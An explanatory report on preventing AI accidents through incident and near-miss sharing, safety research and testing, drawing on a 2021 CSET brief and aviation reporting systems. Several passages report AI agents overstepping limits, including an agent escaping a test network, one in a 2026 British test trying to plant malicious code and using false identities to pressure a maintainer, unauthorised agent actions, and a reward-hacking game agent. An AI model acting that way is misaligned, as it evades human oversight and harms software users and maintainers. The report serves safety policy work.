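# Preventing AI accidents: incident reporting, near-miss sharing, safety research funding, and standards and testing

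## What is an AI accident, and what has been proposed to prevent one?

An AI accident is an unintended event in which an artificial intelligence system causes or contributes to harm. Several kinds were on record by the start of the 2020s. Police had arrested innocent people after facial recognition software wrongly matched them to suspects. Self-driving cars had crashed, sometimes because of software faults. Many hospitals had relied on a racially biased algorithm to identify high-risk patients, and some patients of colour may have received worse care as a result.

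Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner (2021) pointed to these cases in their policy brief *AI Accidents* and argued that governments should act before such systems spread through power grids, hospitals and weapons. Both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. They asked the US government to help share information about accidents and near misses, fund AI safety research, fund standards and testing, and cooperate with other countries.

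### Accidents, incidents, near misses and hazards

Writers on AI use these words loosely, and official bodies define them in conflicting ways. The table fixes one meaning for each.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to an incident, whether or not anything has happened yet | Ice on the front steps | A skin-cancer app learned mostly from photographs of pale skin |
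| Near miss | An event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not | A visitor slips and catches the handrail | The app passes a cancer on dark skin as harmless, and a doctor happens to spot it in time |
| Accident | An unintended event that causes harm (for an AI accident, one that an AI system causes or contributes to) | The visitor falls and breaks a wrist | The patient trusts the app and learns of the cancer too late |
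| Incident | An event that caused harm or broke through a control | A child climbs over the barrier around the icy steps | An AI agent gets out of the closed network in which its developer is testing it |

An accident is one kind of incident. The last row shows another kind, in which a safeguard fails but nobody gets hurt. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code. The skin-cancer app is Arnold and Toner's hypothetical example, in which it causes hundreds of deaths before public health researchers notice a rise in late diagnoses.

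The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, draws the lines elsewhere. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, make actual harm the test. An AI incident, on their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to one of four harms:

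- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD calls an event a hazard if such harm could plausibly follow but has not. It counts near misses as hazards too, so an agent that escapes a test network and does no damage is an incident in the table above but a hazard under the OECD's definitions. This grouping obscures a difference between dangerous conditions and near misses. An inspector can look for ice on the steps at any time, but a slip leaves no trace unless somebody describes it.

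In October 2026, US agencies adopted a definition closer to the table's in voluntary guidance on training and testing AI agents. The guidance came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency, CISA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as an occurrence in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight of them or the limits their operator set, whether or not anyone is harmed. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

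Officials could classify one case from July 2026 in three different ways, depending on the definition they used. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that, during a British government test, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and used false identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The case is a hazard under the OECD's definition. It looks like a control incident under the American one, because the agent had already left its task. Most people would call it a near miss.

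### Where accidents end and misuse begins

Arnold and Toner exclude deliberate misuse, in which the technology does what its user wants. For example, an enemy might attack with swarms of drones, and authoritarian governments were already using algorithms to discriminate by race or ideology. The distinction matters for what follows because a company may be willing to describe an accident, while a criminal will not disclose deliberate misuse.

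Official definitions do not always separate accidents from misuse. Perset and Aranda count intentional misuse as "use" of an AI system, so fraud with a cloned voice is an AI incident even though it is not an accident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its summary of a workshop it held in May 2026, uses two classes: attacks on AI systems in one, and misuse, malfunction and unintended actions in the other. NIST may divide its incident-response guide the same way, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Readers of any count of "AI incidents" therefore need to check whose definition it uses.

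Some cases are borderline under any definition. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, insurgents steal the code of an Air Force targeting system and work out which painted patterns it will mistake for an enemy vehicle. They paint those patterns on school buses, and analysts who trust the system order strikes that kill 140 children. The brief classifies this as an accident, even though the insurgents meant harm, because the system failed its operator. By contrast, under the American guidance of October 2026, an action that an agent takes because of an attacker's hidden instructions counts as instructed and is therefore not a control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a firm whose systems an agent has damaged may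 indeed not know at first whether an attacker was steering it.

### How AI systems fail

Arnold and Toner sort failures into three types, a scheme they took from researchers at the AI company DeepMind. They illustrate each type with invented stories, most of them based on real events.

A robustness failure happens when a system malfunctions because it receives unusual or faulty input. Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples, so they are prone to error when real conditions differ even slightly from those examples. Engineers call this distributional shift, and the skin-cancer app is an instance of it. Corrupted data can have the same effect much faster. In one scenario, an electricity company lets a program, OptiVolt, start and stop its power stations according to expected profit. During routine debugging, an engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated figures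 showing a huge oversupply of power into a public data feed. The error lasts a few seconds, but in that time OptiVolt shuts down several large plants, causing a regional blackout.

In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers or operators intended. The brief illustrates this by continuing its fictional OptiVolt scenario. The company has taught the program to discard obviously wrong data, and a heat wave sends electricity prices soaring. OptiVolt speeds up and throttles the turbines to profit from every local price difference, but its algorithm ignores wear on the equipment. In the fifth week of heat, dozens of turbines fail and the blackouts return. This time the data were accurate and the program did exactly what its makers had built it to do. In the extreme form, called reward hacking, a system satisfies its objective as literally specified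 but defeats the purpose. In one real case, researchers watched a system playing a video game learn to set its boat on fire because doing so earned points.

An assurance failure occurs when people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Modern AI systems have too many possible states to test exhaustively. Engineers can learn about average behaviour by checking a sample of decisions by hand, but this tells them little about extreme cases. They also struggle to explain why a system acted as it did. People who have seen a system perform well tend to stop watching it. The brief's example is Routr, a program that directs New York's ambulances to hospitals with free beds during a bad flu season. It works well through November and December. On 1 January it begins sending patients from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens, and some of them die in ambulances stuck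 in traffic. The dispatchers noticed the odd pattern that night but didn't intervene, because Routr's earlier odd decisions had always proved right.

The types overlap. Something about the change of year seems to have made Routr fail, which looks like a robustness failure, and people then died because the dispatchers trusted it. The scheme is more useful for working out what a developer or operator could have done differently than for classifying accidents. The scenarios also show only how an accident might unfold, not how often one would happen.

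The brief goes on to five conditions that should make accidents likelier or more severe:

- Competitive pressure, which tempts companies and armies to deploy faulty systems or to skimp on testing and training.
- Complexity, where many parts depend on one another in obscure ways, so that one error spreads and its cause is hard to find.
- Speed, when a system acts before any human operator can notice a problem.
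- Untrained or distracted users, who trust a simple-looking interface too much or lose concentration over long stretches of routine use.
- Many copies of one model, so that a single flaw can appear everywhere at once, as when every car in a fleet runs the same image recognition software.

Arnold and Toner inferred these from earlier AI accidents and from disasters in other technologies, but did not measure them. Their example of competitive pressure is the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in a hurry to compete with an Airbus model. Two crashes killed hundreds of people. They acknowledge that the aircraft did not use machine learning.

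### The four recommendations

Arnold and Toner wrote that better technology and pressure from consumers might reduce accidents but were unlikely to do enough on their own. They gave little argument for this in the brief before turning to what the federal government should do.

The brief's first recommendation is to "facilitate information sharing about AI accidents and near misses". It says the government should consider a central repository of AI accident reports, and it names two models. One is the aviation database of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates crashes. The other is the Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a type of body through which firms in one industry exchange security warnings. The endnote on the aviation database links to the board's accident synopses, so the database is a better model for reporting accidents than for reporting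 near misses.

Companies would need some reason to disclose their failures. Arnold and Toner suggested that the government could promise confidentiality for sensitive commercial information in the reports, develop common reporting standards, or require disclosure of certain types of incident, as Congress was then considering for cyberattacks. They did not choose between encouraging disclosure through confidentiality and requiring it.

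The second recommendation is to invest in AI safety research and development. Government and industry were spending billions of dollars a year on AI research, but according to the brief, almost none of it went to safety. Arnold and Toner wanted public money for work on robustness, specification and assurance, and for making AI engineering more rigorous. They cited as precedents federal research that led to encryption protocols and the sensors used in modern airbags. The defence authorisation act for 2021 had already called on the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy to invest in "trustworthy AI", though the amount of funding was still unknown.

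Third, the government should invest in standards and testing capacity. In 2021 there was no accepted definition of safe AI and no standard way to test a working system for accident risk. Arnold and Toner asked Congress to fund a National AI Testbed and NIST to build it. This digital platform would provide standardised datasets, code and test environments on which public bodies and companies could stress-test their systems. They also saw a role for specialised regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration. NIST launched a testbed programme in July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

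The last recommendation is to work internationally through the OECD, standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and research alliances with allied countries. The brief also suggests that the United States could engage China on accident prevention, since both face the same risks.

### What has changed since 2021

When Arnold and Toner wrote, most AI ranked newsfeeds, targeted advertisements or recognised speech, and most of the disasters they imagined harmed people through a machine such as a turbine or an ambulance. AI agents now work for hours without supervision, write and debug code, manage email and shop, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* from February 2026. Such agents act on live computer systems and can harm strangers through software alone. TechRadar reports that four leading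 developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026. California, New York and the European Union have now passed laws that require some developers to report certain events.

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and standards, which companies mostly adopt by choice. One of its centres began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI and implies nothing about how capable the systems are.

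CAISSI tests AI models for dangers to national security, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October guidance asks developers to share details of control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA. This also gives CAISSI a part in the first of Arnold and Toner's proposals. CAISSI's remit is also commercial. Its tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

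The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, tests advanced models. It ran the July 2026 exercise in which the agent tried to plant malicious code. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to it.

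## Why would sharing failures and near misses prevent accidents?

Arnold and Toner first recommend that AI companies share reports of accidents and near misses, because any one company will have few serious accidents to learn from. A company may run an AI system for years without a serious accident, even though the system already has the fault that will eventually cause one. Companies with similar systems will have more accidents between them, and each accident could warn the others. Near misses are more common than accidents, and if they come from the same faults, engineers can use them to find a fault before it hurts anyone. Companies that pool their reports should therefore find dangerous faults sooner than companies that keep them private.

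### A worked example

Suppose that AI agents at each of five companies carry out 2 million tasks a year, and that one task in every 10 million ends in a serious accident. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. Each company should expect 0.2 accidents a year, or one every five years on average. If accidents happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare random events. The chance that a company has no accident in a given year is then e^(−0.2), or about 82%. The five companies together should expect one accident a year, and the chance that they have none is e^(−1), or about 37%.

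If there are also 100 near misses for every accident, one company sees about 20 near misses a year and the group sees about 100. The relative 95% margin of error on the near-miss rate is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the count, so it shrinks as reports accumulate.

| In one year | One company | Five companies together |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 2 million | 10 million |
| Expected accidents | 0.2 | 1 |
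| Chance of no accident | 82% | 37% |
| Expected near misses | 20 | 100 |
| Margin of error on the near-miss rate | about 44% | about 20% |

A company whose near misses rise from 20 to 28 can't tell whether its agents have become more dangerous or it has had an unlucky year. If companies pooled their reports and saw the same 40% rise, from 100 to 140, it would be hard to explain by chance.

Pooling also helps engineers find causes. Suppose one fault produces 5% of all near misses. A single company expects to see it once a year and has only a 26% chance of seeing it at least twice, the point at which it might start to look like more than a fluke. The group expects five cases a year and has a 96% chance of seeing at least two. Finding causes probably matters more for prevention than the margin of error does, because engineers need to know what to fix.

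### Where the example could go wrong

The arithmetic assumes that events are independent, that the ratio of near misses to accidents is stable, and that both have the same causes. It also assumes that companies notice and report every near miss. If companies reported only a tenth of them, the group would have 10 reports a year and a margin of error of about 62%, larger than a single company could get by watching its own agents carefully.

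AI near misses may not be independent, because many copies of one model can hit the same flaw at once. If near misses came in bursts of five, the group's 100 reports would give no better an estimate of the underlying rate than 20 independent ones, and the margin of error would be back at 44%.

A bigger difficulty is that a count of near misses gives an accident rate only if we already know how many near misses occur for each accident, and we can't learn that without counting accidents. Estimating this ratio to within 20% would take about 100 accidents, or a century of the group's experience, and the ratio would have changed many times by then. For example, a better safeguard turns would-be accidents into near misses, so the number of near misses can rise as a system gets safer.

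In the 1930s, H. W. Heinrich claimed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody, and safety engineers have argued about the ratio since. His followers draw it as a triangle with the major injury at the top. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) separates two claims in the theory as handed down: that less and more severe events occur in a ratio that forms a triangle, and that both have similar causes. The case for sharing near misses depends much more on the claim about causes than on the ratio.

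The evidence for the ratio is weak. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Fred Manuele, a prominent critic, pointed out that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why, and that the original files do not exist, so nobody can check Heinrich's work. Heinrich also blamed 88% of accidents on unsafe acts by people and only 10% on unsafe machines, which steers investigators towards individual mistakes and away from design. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, describes the problem as part of a wider habit of accepting what people say or write without adequate evidence. An AI developer therefore cannot use 300:29:1, a ratio from factory work, as a forecast, although Manuele's objections do not prove that near misses and accidents have different causes.

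### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The sociologist Andrew Hopkins describes how it happened in Risk & Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010). Operators were filling a column that had no automatic cut-out and kept going until it overflowed. About a road tanker's load of petrol escaped from the top of a tower, fell to the ground and formed a vapour cloud, which caught fire and exploded.

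In Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the board's chair told reporters that BP judged its safety record by injuries to individuals, from things like slips and falls. Those injuries were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, because falls are common enough to show up in a year's statistics, while explosions are so rare that a refinery can look safe until it has one. Hopkins thinks the low injury rate at Texas City gave BP's chief executive unwarranted confidence. The federal workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake. One of the board's investigators told Oil & Gas Journal that the regulator concentrated on sites with high injury rates and had carried out only one planned inspection of the refinery's process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions), in 1998.

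This is evidence against assuming that all small failures are related to large ones. By analogy, a developer could halve the number of wrong answers its chatbot gives and learn nothing about whether its agents can break out of a test network.

The same disaster also supports studying near misses, provided that they closely resemble the feared accident. In the previous ten years, six releases from the same tower had each produced a vapour cloud at or near ground level. Operators shut down the unit on two of these occasions and called out firefighters on four. Any of the six clouds could have exploded if something nearby had ignited the vapour. BP investigated each release without questioning the basic design, and after the explosion investigators had to piece the history together from scattered records.

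A single file of those six releases might have made the pattern obvious, but BP might still not have acted on it. Hopkins argues that paying attention to near misses was of little use when the company was unwilling to spend the money needed to prevent them. BP could have fitted automatic cut-outs or burned off escaping vapour with a flare, but it had ordered a 25% cut in operating costs six years before the explosion. The refinery's process safety manager understood the danger and had co-written an article on the lessons of an earlier BP accident in Scotland, but he did not report to the site manager and had little influence. Information from other companies would be of little use for the same reason if it reached only people without the authority to spend money or stop work.

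### When a near miss feels like a success

Even people who hear about a near miss and can act on it may draw the wrong conclusion. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly differently from the manager who failed, even though only luck had separated the near miss from failure.

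Dillon and Tinsley's other experiments tested how learning about near misses affects people's choices. In one, they gave two groups the same information about past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across these experiments, people with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that lower estimates of the danger did not account for that choice. Such estimates could have justified it, since a system that keeps surviving near misses may be sturdier than anyone thought. But people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely. These were judgements about test scenarios, so it is unclear how strong the effect is inside a company that has engineers to investigate each event.

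Later work found that the effect is not inevitable. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses hazards such as a hurricane and a storm bearing down on an oil rig to explain why some types of near miss lead to complacency and others to action. Leadership may matter too. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a study of NASA's safety climate found that people there recognised near misses more often when leaders put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency and stressed the project's importance.

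A list of near misses without explanations could do harm. Suppose a report records only that an AI agent tried and failed to leave its test network. If a filter blocked the agent as designed, that is some evidence that the filter works, but if the agent happened to try an address that was offline that day, the event is evidence of a hole in the network. A useful report would have to explain why the agent failed and what would have happened with slightly worse luck.

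### Why companies hold back

A company that reports a failure bears most of the harm from doing so, while much of the benefit goes to others. The report may be used as evidence in a lawsuit, put off customers, help a competitor or leak. NGSS, a security company, reported software flaws to CERT, a government-sponsored centre. In January 2003 NGSS claimed that CERT had passed the details to third parties, and it broke off relations with the centre (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005, *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*).

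A less obvious reason for silence would remain even if none of these things happened. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) presents a mathematical model of two companies that each want to avoid a computer break-in. Each company chooses how much to spend on security to minimise its total expected cost, which is the probability of a break-in times the resulting loss, plus the spending itself. When one company shares what it has learned, the other gets part of the benefit of the first company's spending for free.

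In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a company as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose two companies would each spend $9 million without sharing, and an enforceable agreement makes each share half of what it learns. Each now spends $6 million and receives information worth $3 million from the other, so each saves $3 million and is as secure as before.

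If one company quietly stops sharing, its partner receives nothing and goes back to spending $9 million. The company that stopped still receives half of its partner's knowledge, so it can stay as safe as before by spending only $4.5 million, saving another $1.5 million. The partner gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to keep sharing, and both end up spending $9 million again. Gordon and colleagues prove more generally that if each company can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of those who answered a question about whom their company notified after a security incident said nobody, while fewer than 10% of respondents said they notified an ISAC.

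Enforced sharing lowers each company's total costs in this model, but it does not always make the companies safer. In one numerical example, a company that receives shared information cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a break-in rises by about 4%. An AI company could likewise respond to warnings from its competitors by shrinking its own testing team.

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a less bleak conclusion by accounting for customers and prices. In their model, when a company shares security information with a competitor, customers trust the competitor more and buy more from it. Some sharing is profitable even though it helps the competitor, because stronger demand lets the competitor raise its prices, and the first company can then raise its own. Companies share more in industries where products are close substitutes, because they have more to gain there from avoiding price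 competition, and larger companies share more than smaller ones. No company shares everything, because by that point the possible losses from leaks outweigh the gain. If sharing puts customers off instead, companies share nothing.

Neither model is about AI, and it is not obvious which fits better. That depends largely on whether customers would see frequent accident reports as a sign of a responsible industry or a dangerous one. In both models, companies left to themselves do less than would be best for everyone. Gal-Or and Ghose find that an industry body that maximised its members' joint profits would share more than companies acting separately, but still less than the public interest requires, because it would ignore the benefit to customers. Its members might also use it to fix prices, which Gal-Or and Ghose think the law should prevent. An AI accident can also harm people who have never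 bought anything from the developer, and a company has little commercial reason to count the benefit to them when sharing prevents an accident.

This is the economic case for government involvement. Gordon and colleagues describe a scheme in which each member of a sharing body pays for the losses that other members actually suffer, and receives a fixed sum equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. Each company would then care about the others' losses as much as its own, and the payments would cancel out on average. The body would have to verify every loss and know each member's risks in detail, which seems hopeless for a technology as new as AI. Gordon and colleagues also mention subsidies tied to the amount of sharing, government-subsidised insurance and regulation, and they warn that badly designed incentives could encourage security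 breaches.

A legal duty to report is the most direct of these remedies, but it works better for accidents than for near misses, which often leave nothing for an inspector to find. To learn about near misses, a government has to give the people involved a reason to report them. Aviation regulators did this by promising not to punish pilots for honest errors they reported themselves.

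## How does aviation learn from near misses?

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, through cloud and turbulence. When the plane was 44 miles out, a controller cleared the crew for the approach. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude he had seen on a drawing of the approach. Another part of the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the stretch he was flying. He noticed that figure on the way down, discussed it with his crew and decided it didn't apply. The plane hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

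Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach, missed the mountain and landed safely. They realised the mistake only when they reviewed the approach afterwards. Their airline had recently started a programme that let pilots report anonymously and promised not to punish them, so they reported it. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, the airline then contacted the control tower at Dulles and asked several of its other pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend a change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, but it did warn its own crews. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), a history of the reporting system that grew out of the crash, names the airline as United and explains that there was no accepted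 way to get such a warning to everyone else.

The FAA had also failed to act on what it knew, though people usually tell this as a story about one company's failure to share information. The Air Force and TWA had both told the FAA that pilots might misread the phrase "cleared for the approach". The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* reproduces the NTSB's verdict, which lists as a contributing factor the FAA's failure to clear up the confusion after knowing about it for several years. A shared warning might have saved Flight 514, but so might clearer wording, which the FAA could have introduced without hearing about the United flight.

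### What happens to a report

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and soon decided it would work better if someone else received the reports. It chose NASA, which cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

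Suppose a pilot today misreads a clearance and descends 500 feet too low before noticing. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the pilot must describe the event on a form, online or on paper, and send it to NASA within ten days to qualify for protection. The form has an identification strip with the pilot's name and contact details.

Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days, according to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If the report describes a crime, NASA passes it to the Justice Department and the FAA; if it describes an accident, NASA passes it to the NTSB and the FAA. In both cases the name stays attached. Otherwise, an analyst may telephone the pilot to clear up details. NASA then removes anything that could identify the people involved, stamps the strip with the date and sends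 it back without keeping a copy. It later destroys the original report.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having reported. The FAA may still learn about the descent from another source, such as a controller, and find that the pilot broke a rule. It will nevertheless impose no fine or suspension if the pilot can show that the report went in on time, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
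- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The FAA also promises not to use the report itself as evidence, except in cases of crimes and accidents. It says that no breach of confidentiality has occurred under NASA's management.

This arrangement gives pilots a selfish reason to report, since filing a report can protect them from a penalty. It probably also skews what they report, because the protection is most useful for mistakes that the FAA might discover anyway and useless for hazards that involve no rule violation, although people report those too.

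If the analysts see an urgent danger, they send an alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023, for example, they wrote to Los Angeles airport about confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that the markings met the standards, but that it would repaint, enlarge and move an X on a disused piece of pavement so that pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway. NASA's ASRS has no authority to order such changes or make them itself.

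NASA's ASRS now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Since 1976, it has received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts. February 2026 was a quieter month, with 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports. Reports that don't lead to alerts can still be useful, because NASA publishes a selection in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter, and researchers use them to study subjects such as fatigue. But reading reports costs money. In an older InvestigateWest article, the director of ASRS said that its funding had been flat since 1997, and only 20% of reports were fully processed at the time.

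The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. ASRS received about 400 a month in its early days and more than 20 times as many in 2023, mainly because people became more willing to report and found it easier to do so. A fall is just as hard to interpret. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the Air Charter Safety Foundation describes a drop in reports from charter operators as an encouraging sign, but promises to check that "reporting fatigue" isn't the explanation.

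### What the other systems add

ASRS is one of several systems, each of which makes up for some weakness in the others.

Accident investigation is the oldest way aviation learns from failures. Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation, maintained by the UN's aviation agency (ICAO), makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame. It also asks investigators to publish a final report within twelve months where possible (Wood 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticise the regulator as well as airlines and pilots. The NTSB's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,436 investigative reports and 131 new safety recommendations in the year. The recommendations are not binding, but the Department of Transportation must reply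 within 90 days to those addressed to it.

Investigators can spend a year on one event and study it in more depth than any reporting system can, but they usually start after people have died. NASA ASRS's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* notes that investigators often must reconstruct the causes from incomplete facts, and that a surviving crew member may have strong reasons not to admit an error. After a near miss, the crew are alive and can explain what they were thinking.

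Airlines also run their own self-reporting programmes. A pilot's report goes to a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and the pilots' union. Unlike NASA, the airline can change its training or procedures in response. Controllers have a parallel programme. Their union has agreements with 35 airlines to share reports between the two programmes, so reviewers can compare what the pilot and the controller each thought was happening.

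Unlike these methods, automatic flight-data analysis doesn't depend on somebody noticing a problem and being willing to describe it. Computers search the recordings from ordinary flights for events such as collision warnings. This catches problems that pilots miss or would rather not mention, but the recordings can't show why a pilot did something.

Since 2007 a national programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) has pooled data from many airlines. MITRE, a non-profit, removes identifying details, combines the data with radar and weather records, and lets each airline compare itself with the rest. ASIAS had 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). One airline told the NTSB that its data took three to six months to appear. ASIAS looks for patterns and does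 not evaluate individual events.

Europe relies more on mandatory reporting. Under the EU's Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report listed types of event within 72 hours. The regulation bars employers from punishing people for what they report, except for wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* contrasts this with the lack of a mandatory scheme in the United States, which slightly overstates the difference, since American controllers must report events such as planes coming too close together. More importantly, the European regulation requires an organisation that finds a safety risk to choose a remedy, carry it out in good time and check whether it worked, while ASRS puts no such duty on the people who receive its alerts.

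### Does any of this prevent accidents?

NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable". It points instead to changes that ASRS reports helped bring about, such as the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. These changes show that regulators used the reports, though they might have made the same changes without them.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of US airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed in the late 1990s, set out to cut the fatality risk in US commercial aviation by 80% in ten years. It studied past accidents, worked out which changes would have prevented most of them, and got its members to adopt those changes voluntarily. By 2008 the risk had fallen by 83%. NASA ASRS (2021) lists CAST among the industry groups that receive ASRS findings.

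Nobody ran a comparison to show how much of that fall was due to CAST, and the FAA has also credited new aircraft and regulations. Better equipment clearly mattered. After the crash of Flight 514, the FAA ordered airlines to install ground-proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when a plane is about to fly into terrain. The agency says these systems helped reduce such crashes from one in every 3 million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, credits much of today's safety to these warnings and to clearer communication between pilots and controllers.

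The safety gains from technology are partly gains from learning, because somebody has to find out which equipment is worth installing. Investigators studied crashes into terrain, and regulators then required a device that prevents them. But this is better evidence for learning from accidents than from near misses. CAST's early work also started from accidents.

Denmark offers a more direct test of whether legal protection makes people report. In 2001 it introduced a law that protected people in air traffic control from punishment if they reported within 72 hours, except in cases of accident, sabotage or substance abuse. Peter Nørbjerg wrote in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) that controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year. Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from about 15 a year to between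 40 and 50.

Flying in Denmark is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year, so most of the rise must have come from events that controllers would not have reported before. If so, the old system captured no more than about a third of these events. But the same law also made it an offence not to report, so comparing the number of reports before and after it can't separate the effect of the protection from that of the duty to report, or show whether accidents fell.

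In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Sullivan used records of accidents and lesser incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997 to test whether an airline learned more when its past problems had varied causes or similar ones. Airlines whose problems had varied causes went on to have lower accident rates. Haunschild and Sullivan explain this by saying that people tend to settle for a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot, after a run of similar problems, but search more deeply when the problems are mixed. The benefit went mainly to specialist airlines. Generalist airlines, which ran a wider range of operations, learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology. This gives some support for sharing between companies, but suggests that some gain more from it than others.

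Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied near misses in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), using US data from 1990 to 2007. They compared each airline with itself over time, so permanent differences between airlines could not explain the result. Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear sign of danger.

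This fits Dillon and Tinsley's earlier experiments, in which people treated a lucky escape much like a success. The study can't fully rule out the effects of other changes at the same airlines over the same years, and its data end just as ASIAS was starting. It is still the most relevant evidence here, and it counts against the idea that companies will learn from near misses merely because they have a record of them. A reporting system should be most useful for the near misses that airlines ignored, since people notice terrifying escapes without a database.

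### The 2025 collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines passenger jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

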